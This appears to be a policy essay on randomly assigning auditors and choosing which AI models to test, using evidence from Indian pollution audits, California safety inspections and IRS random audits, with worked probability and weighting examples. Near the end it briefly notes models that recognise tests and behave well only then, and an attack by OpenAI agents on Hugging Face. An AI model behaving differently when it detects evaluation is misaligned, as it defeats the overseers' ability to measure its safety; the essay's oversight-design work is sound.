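The strongest evidence about assigning testers at random comes from factories in India. Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required certain highly polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. The plants chose and paid their own auditors. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports on a two-year experiment that changed this arrangement for about half of 473 plants, most of them textile factories.

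The old system already had safeguards. An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certificate for inaccurate reports. Even so, auditors and plants said a report could cost as little as 10,000 rupees (about $200), while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Many auditors evidently skipped some of the measurements.

For the plants in the new scheme, the researchers made four changes:

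- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report found.
- They sent engineers from independent colleges to repeat a random 20 percent of the readings without warning.
- In the second year, they paid accurate auditors more. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

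The engineers also repeated readings at plants that still hired their own auditors. For suspended particles, an air pollutant, those auditors had reported that 93 percent of plants were within the legal limit, most of them just below it. The engineers found that 59 percent were over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 percent of these auditors' readings falsely showed compliance.

The new scheme cut these false reports by about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more violations at the plants in the scheme. The improvement therefore can't have come just from more honest firms joining the scheme. For AI, this suggests that how developers hire and pay testers deserves as much attention as the testers' character.

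About six months after the last audits, the plants' emissions were also 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than those of the comparison plants. Part of this gap comes from extreme readings at a few comparison plants, and capping those readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The dirtiest plants seem to have made most of the cuts, while the share of readings within the limit barely rose. This is consistent with how the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the study, it had cut off the water or electricity of about one plant in ten. More honest reports on AI models would probably change developers' behaviour less if nobody could act on them.

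The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they can't tell how much random assignment contributed by itself. They think each change depends on the others. A randomly assigned auditor can't do the work if the fee doesn't cover it, and if plants hire their own auditors, an auditor can still profit from a reputation for leniency despite facing re-checks. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay had an effect of its own, but the researchers did not randomise that change separately.

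The scheme also did not make plants more likely to submit an audit report. In each of the two years, about 30 percent of the plants in it submitted none, roughly the same share as among plants outside it. Assigning testers at random is therefore not enough if developers can still avoid the test.

### When targeted inspections work better

The same researchers got much weaker results from randomly choosing which plants to inspect. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled an Indian regulator's inspection rate for some plants and required it to assign the extra inspections at random. Compliance rose only slightly. The random inspections found fewer extreme violators than those the regulator targeted itself.

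The regulator inspected the plants it expected to be dirtiest as often as ten times a year, and half of all plants less than once a year. In simulations based on the experiment, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random inspections.

This is good evidence against replacing an informed regulator's judgement with a lottery, but it doesn't support letting companies choose, since the regulator had the discretion. An AI regulator could target its tests in the same way if it had useful signals, such as incident reports or earlier results. It would still need some random tests to check whether those signals identified the right systems.

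### Workplace inspections in California

Random inspections improved workplace safety in California. From 1996 to 2006, the state's workplace safety agency randomly picked some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of them with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not picked. The inspected workplaces had 9.4 percent fewer injuries and 26 percent lower injury costs. Both estimates are imprecise, and the true fall in injuries could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 18 percent.

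Levine (2012), in testimony to Congress with the same title, explained why ordinary inspections can't show whether inspections work. Inspectors often visit after an accident, and injury rates usually fall after a bad spell even without a visit. Inspectors also make firms keep fuller injury logs, so an inspection can seem to cause injuries. The researchers avoided this second problem by using insurance claims. Anyone studying AI audits would face the same problem if a developer began to record incidents properly only after its first audit.

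Levine also described a selection effect in a voluntary federal scheme for workplaces with good safety practices. Its members have far fewer injuries than their industries' averages, but a workplace needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. The members' good record therefore doesn't show that the scheme makes anybody safer. Likewise, a good record among AI developers who volunteer for testing doesn't show that the testing makes their systems safer.

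The California lottery decided which workplaces the agency inspected but not when, so the study gives no evidence about the effect of surprise. It also doesn't measure whether the threat of inspection made uninspected workplaces safer. Random audits of AI would depend heavily on this deterrence, because most systems would not be selected in any one year. A developer with a one in five chance of being tested would profit on average from cutting corners unless the penalty were at least five times the savings.

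### What random tax audits can measure

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) uses random audits mainly to measure how much tax people fail to pay. Its ordinary audits can't measure this directly because they target suspicious returns. Erard (2002), in *Compliance Measurement and Workload Selection with Operational Audit Data*, gives a hypothetical example in which the IRS flags every return that claims more than $1,000 in charitable donations. An examiner sees that half of them have proper receipts and sends only the other half for audit. The auditors find donations overstated by an average of 25 percent. Applying that figure to all the flagged returns would greatly overstate the error, because the returns with receipts were accurate.

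The error is in the opposite direction from the one in records of voluntary AI evaluations, because tax inspectors pick the worst cases while developers tend to submit the best. In both, the tested group differs from the rest for reasons the analyst can't see in the data.

To get round this, the IRS also audits a random sample of returns. Congressional Research Service (2023) notes that the sample provides information on honest taxpayers and on cheats whom the usual detection tools might miss. These audits are expensive. The IRS cut the sample from about 45,000 returns for 2001 to 4,000 for 2021, according to GAO's *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by Congress's audit office. It drew 1,500 of those 4,000 from the whole population and picked the other 2,500 because they seemed likely to owe a lot more tax.

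Random audits can also be slow. Johnson writes in *Delayed IRS Tax Gap Estimates Could Obscure Policy And Staffing Impacts* that the latest tax gap projection, for 2022, still relies partly on audits of returns from 2014 to 2016. A delay like that would make a random audit of AI models useless, since hardly anyone would still be using the models by then.

A more serious weakness is that random selection doesn't help if the test misses what it is meant to detect. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2025) examined random audits of 105,167 taxpayers for 2006 to 2013. The auditors found that 4 to 5 percent of income went unreported in most income groups, but less than 1 percent among the richest 0.01 percent, which made the very rich look like the most honest taxpayers in the country.

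The auditors missed nearly all the money hidden in offshore accounts, and they usually didn't check whether private businesses had reported their income properly. The random audits alone suggest that the top 1 percent account for about 11 percent of unreported income. After correcting for these two gaps, Guyton and colleagues put the share at 20 to 44 percent. They stress that the problem was how the IRS audited people at the time, not random selection.

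### Sixty versions and twelve tests

Suppose 60 versions of frontier models qualify for testing in a year, and testers can do 12 full evaluations. The organiser closes the list and then draws 12 versions, using a random number that nobody could have known in advance, such as the result of a public lottery. Each version has a one in five chance of being tested.

A developer with five versions on the list escapes altogether with probability

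48/60 × 47/59 × 46/58 × 45/57 × 44/56 ≈ 0.31

so the chance that the draw catches at least one of its versions is 0.69. If six of the 60 versions have a serious flaw, whoever made them, the chance of catching at least one of those is 0.75. These figures assume that a test always finds the flaw. If it finds only four flaws in five, the 0.75 falls to 0.66.

Choosing at random also lets readers draw conclusions about versions that nobody tested. Suppose all 12 tested versions turn out to be sound. If the developers had chosen them, the other 48, or 80 percent of the field, could all be flawed. But if 12 or more of the 60 were flawed, a random draw would miss all of them less than 5 percent of the time. With a random draw, readers can therefore be 95 percent confident that no more than 11 of the 60 versions, or 18 percent, are flawed.

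If a model might help somebody build a biological weapon, an 80 percent chance that a random draw leaves it untested is unacceptable. The organiser could instead always test the six most capable versions and draw six of the other 54 at random, much as the IRS splits its audits between targeted and random selection.

| | Draw 12 of the 60 | Test the top six, draw six of the other 54 |
|---|---|---|
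| Chance that a given top-six version gets a test | 20% | 100% |
| Chance for any other version | 20% | 11% |
| Chance of testing a developer with five versions, none in the top six | 69% | 46% |
| Chance of catching at least one of six flawed versions, none in the top six | 75% | 52% |
| Same, if at least one of the six is in the top six | 75% | 100% |
| Most flawed versions compatible with 12 clean tests (95% confidence) | 11 of 60 | 20 of 60 |

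If serious flaws are equally common among strong and weak models, both designs have a 75 percent chance of catching one. The mixed design is better if strong models are more often flawed, or if their flaws would do more damage. The second condition seems very likely to hold for hacking and biological weapons. However, the public learns less about smaller developers under the mixed design, and the simple draw may be better for everyday harms such as bias or bad medical advice.

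Developers could still influence which models are tested. They could understate a model's abilities to keep it out of the top six, though it would then go into the draw. They could also pad the list with trivial variants. Adding 20 harmless ones would lower every version's chance in the simple draw from 20 to 15 percent. The organiser could prevent this by treating near-identical variants as one entry and, if that entry was drawn, picking one of them at random.

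### Giving each result the right weight

In the mixed design, the top six versions make up half of the tests but only a tenth of the list, so a plain average of the results would give them too much weight. The usual remedy is inverse-probability weighting, in which the analyst divides each result by the version's chance of being selected. The top six were certain to be tested, so each counts once. Each of the other versions had a one in nine chance, so each of the six drawn counts nine times, for itself and eight untested versions. The weights add up to 6 + 54 = 60, the size of the list.

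Suppose the top six have an average failure rate of 4 percent and the six drawn by lot average 14 percent. The plain average of the 12 results is 9 percent. The weighted average is

(6 × 4 + 54 × 14) ÷ 60 = 13 percent

which is the better estimate for the whole list. Guyton and colleagues used weights in the same way. Taxpayers in the top 1 percent made up about 11 percent of their sample, because the IRS had deliberately audited more of them.

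Weighted results are right on average, but a single test can change them a lot. One more flawed version among the six drawn by lot would raise the estimated number of flawed versions on the list by nine, compared with five in the simple draw. An organiser could make the estimate more stable by pooling results from several years, if models didn't change too much over that time.

The method requires knowing every system's chance of selection. In a voluntary record, nobody knows how likely each developer was to enter, so the analyst has to estimate the weights from a statistical model such as Heckman's. An AI model that its developer keeps off the list has no chance of selection, and no weight can correct for that. A lottery can therefore represent only the models on its list, and listing internal models would probably require a law that makes developers report them.

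### Testing what customers get

The draw determines which version a developer must submit, but the developer might submit something slightly different from what it sells. Testers could check by buying ordinary accounts under names the company doesn't recognise, asking the public product comparable questions and comparing the results with those of the official test.

Suppose the official version gives a harmful answer to 2 percent of questions and the public version to 6 percent. With 500 questions for each, the tester would expect about 10 harmful answers from the first and 30 from the second. If the two versions were the same, chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. This check could reveal a mismatch like the one with Llama 4, even for a model that nobody can download.

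The testers could also choose the dates of these checks at random. If each product had a one in ten chance of a check every month, a developer that quietly switched to a worse version and kept it for a year would face a 72 percent chance of at least one check. Finding a difference wouldn't prove bad faith, since the developer might have made an ordinary update. The tester should ask for an explanation before publishing.

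The tests being compared have to run under the same conditions. If testers had the safeguards switched off in the official test, they would need a second official run with the safeguards on. They would also need fresh questions, because a company that had logged the original ones could recognise them. Testers can't anonymously buy access to internal models or to models that only approved partners can use, such as Mythos 5.1. They might also need legal protection, because a company's terms of use could forbid false names or safety testing.

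### Can it work with so few developers and testers?

Drawing companies at random would make little sense in a field with only about ten important ones. The organiser can instead draw versions and dates, as in the 60-version design. In the simple draw, a developer with five versions would still have none selected in 31 percent of years, though this would happen three years in a row only about 3 percent of the time. Drawing at least one version from every developer would prevent this, and the weights could correct for the unequal chances of selection. If testers have time for every system in a small field, they should test them all rather than draw a sample.

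Some tests involve classified information or unreleased models, so the organiser must draw the tester from those with security clearance. Even a pool of two or three would stop the developer from choosing its own tester, but a lottery would make no difference if only one organisation qualified. That is a reason for governments to clear more testers, including some who don't already work for the agencies that will use the results.

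Twelve evaluations as large as METR's assessment of Anthropic would keep about seven people busy for a year. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) reports that METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI use alone when it investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. Twelve such investigations would cost $4.8 million in AI use, though most tests should need much less.

During that investigation, METR also had to ask OpenAI repeatedly to raise the limit on how much text METR could process per minute, and the final limit was ten times the original. A developer that couldn't refuse a test could still slow it down, so the rules of a random audit should guarantee the tester enough computing power.

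A shortage of testers is a good argument for random selection, because a random sample of 12 can support a conclusion about all 60. But AI systems are also changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, as Krywko describes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, and random selection doesn't solve that problem.

**Models that recognise tests.** A lottery can surprise a developer, but the model may still recognise the test and behave well. The measured failure rate will then be too low, even if the organiser picked the model fairly. Guyton and colleagues found that random tax audits similarly understated evasion by the richest taxpayers. If the most capable models are also the best at recognising tests, a random audit could make them look the safest.

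Checks through ordinary accounts may help, because the requests look more like everyday use. Two teams can also test the same AI model independently, and any flaw that only one of them finds is a sign that there may be others that both missed. They would still miss a flaw that the model hid from everybody. By contrast, the IRS can't audit the same taxpayer twice to see what the first auditor missed, so it relies on a statistical correction for undetected evasion. GAO notes that this correction nearly doubles one part of the estimate, from $145 billion to $278 billion a year.

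Assigning testers at random would help reveal which ones are lenient. If developers choose their testers, one that rarely finds flaws may just work for careful companies. With random assignment, every tester gets a similar mix of models over time, so a large and lasting difference in what they find must come from the testers.

### Proposals for AI

Several proposals would take the choice of auditor away from AI companies. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argues that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditor, or that a central fund should pay. It recommends an oversight board modelled on the one that supervises auditors of American public companies. The board could discipline auditors who broke the rules and require companies to change auditors regularly. Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement that stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They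 also call for urgent work on payment methods that make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine.

These ideas overlap with the Gujarat scheme, and a lottery would give a regulator a simple way to assign auditors without favouritism. The Gujarat evidence is less encouraging about only requiring companies to change auditors regularly, because auditors under the old system falsified their reports despite such a rule. Even that modest reform can be hard to pass. Duflo and colleagues mention that three former heads of the US securities regulator supported it for financial auditors in 2002, without success.

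The experimental evidence for assigning auditors at random comes from factories, and AI companies may respond differently. Under the White House Accord, the six companies will follow the older model of hiring their own auditors, Stan reports. China's rules for chatbots include a random draw, but only of test questions, which the company can draw itself from its own question bank.

The European Commission could probably go further under its existing powers by appointing independent experts at random from a list of qualified organisations. Randomly choosing which model to evaluate might be harder, because the AI Act allows an evaluation only on certain grounds.

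Evaluators could try random selection on public products without waiting for a law. The AI Agent Index lists 30 agents they could draw from. If they picked seven at random and all seven passed a safety test, they could be 95 percent confident that at least 21 of the 30, or 70 percent, would pass. If developers had instead volunteered the seven agents, the same results would let evaluators be sure only of those seven, or 23 percent.
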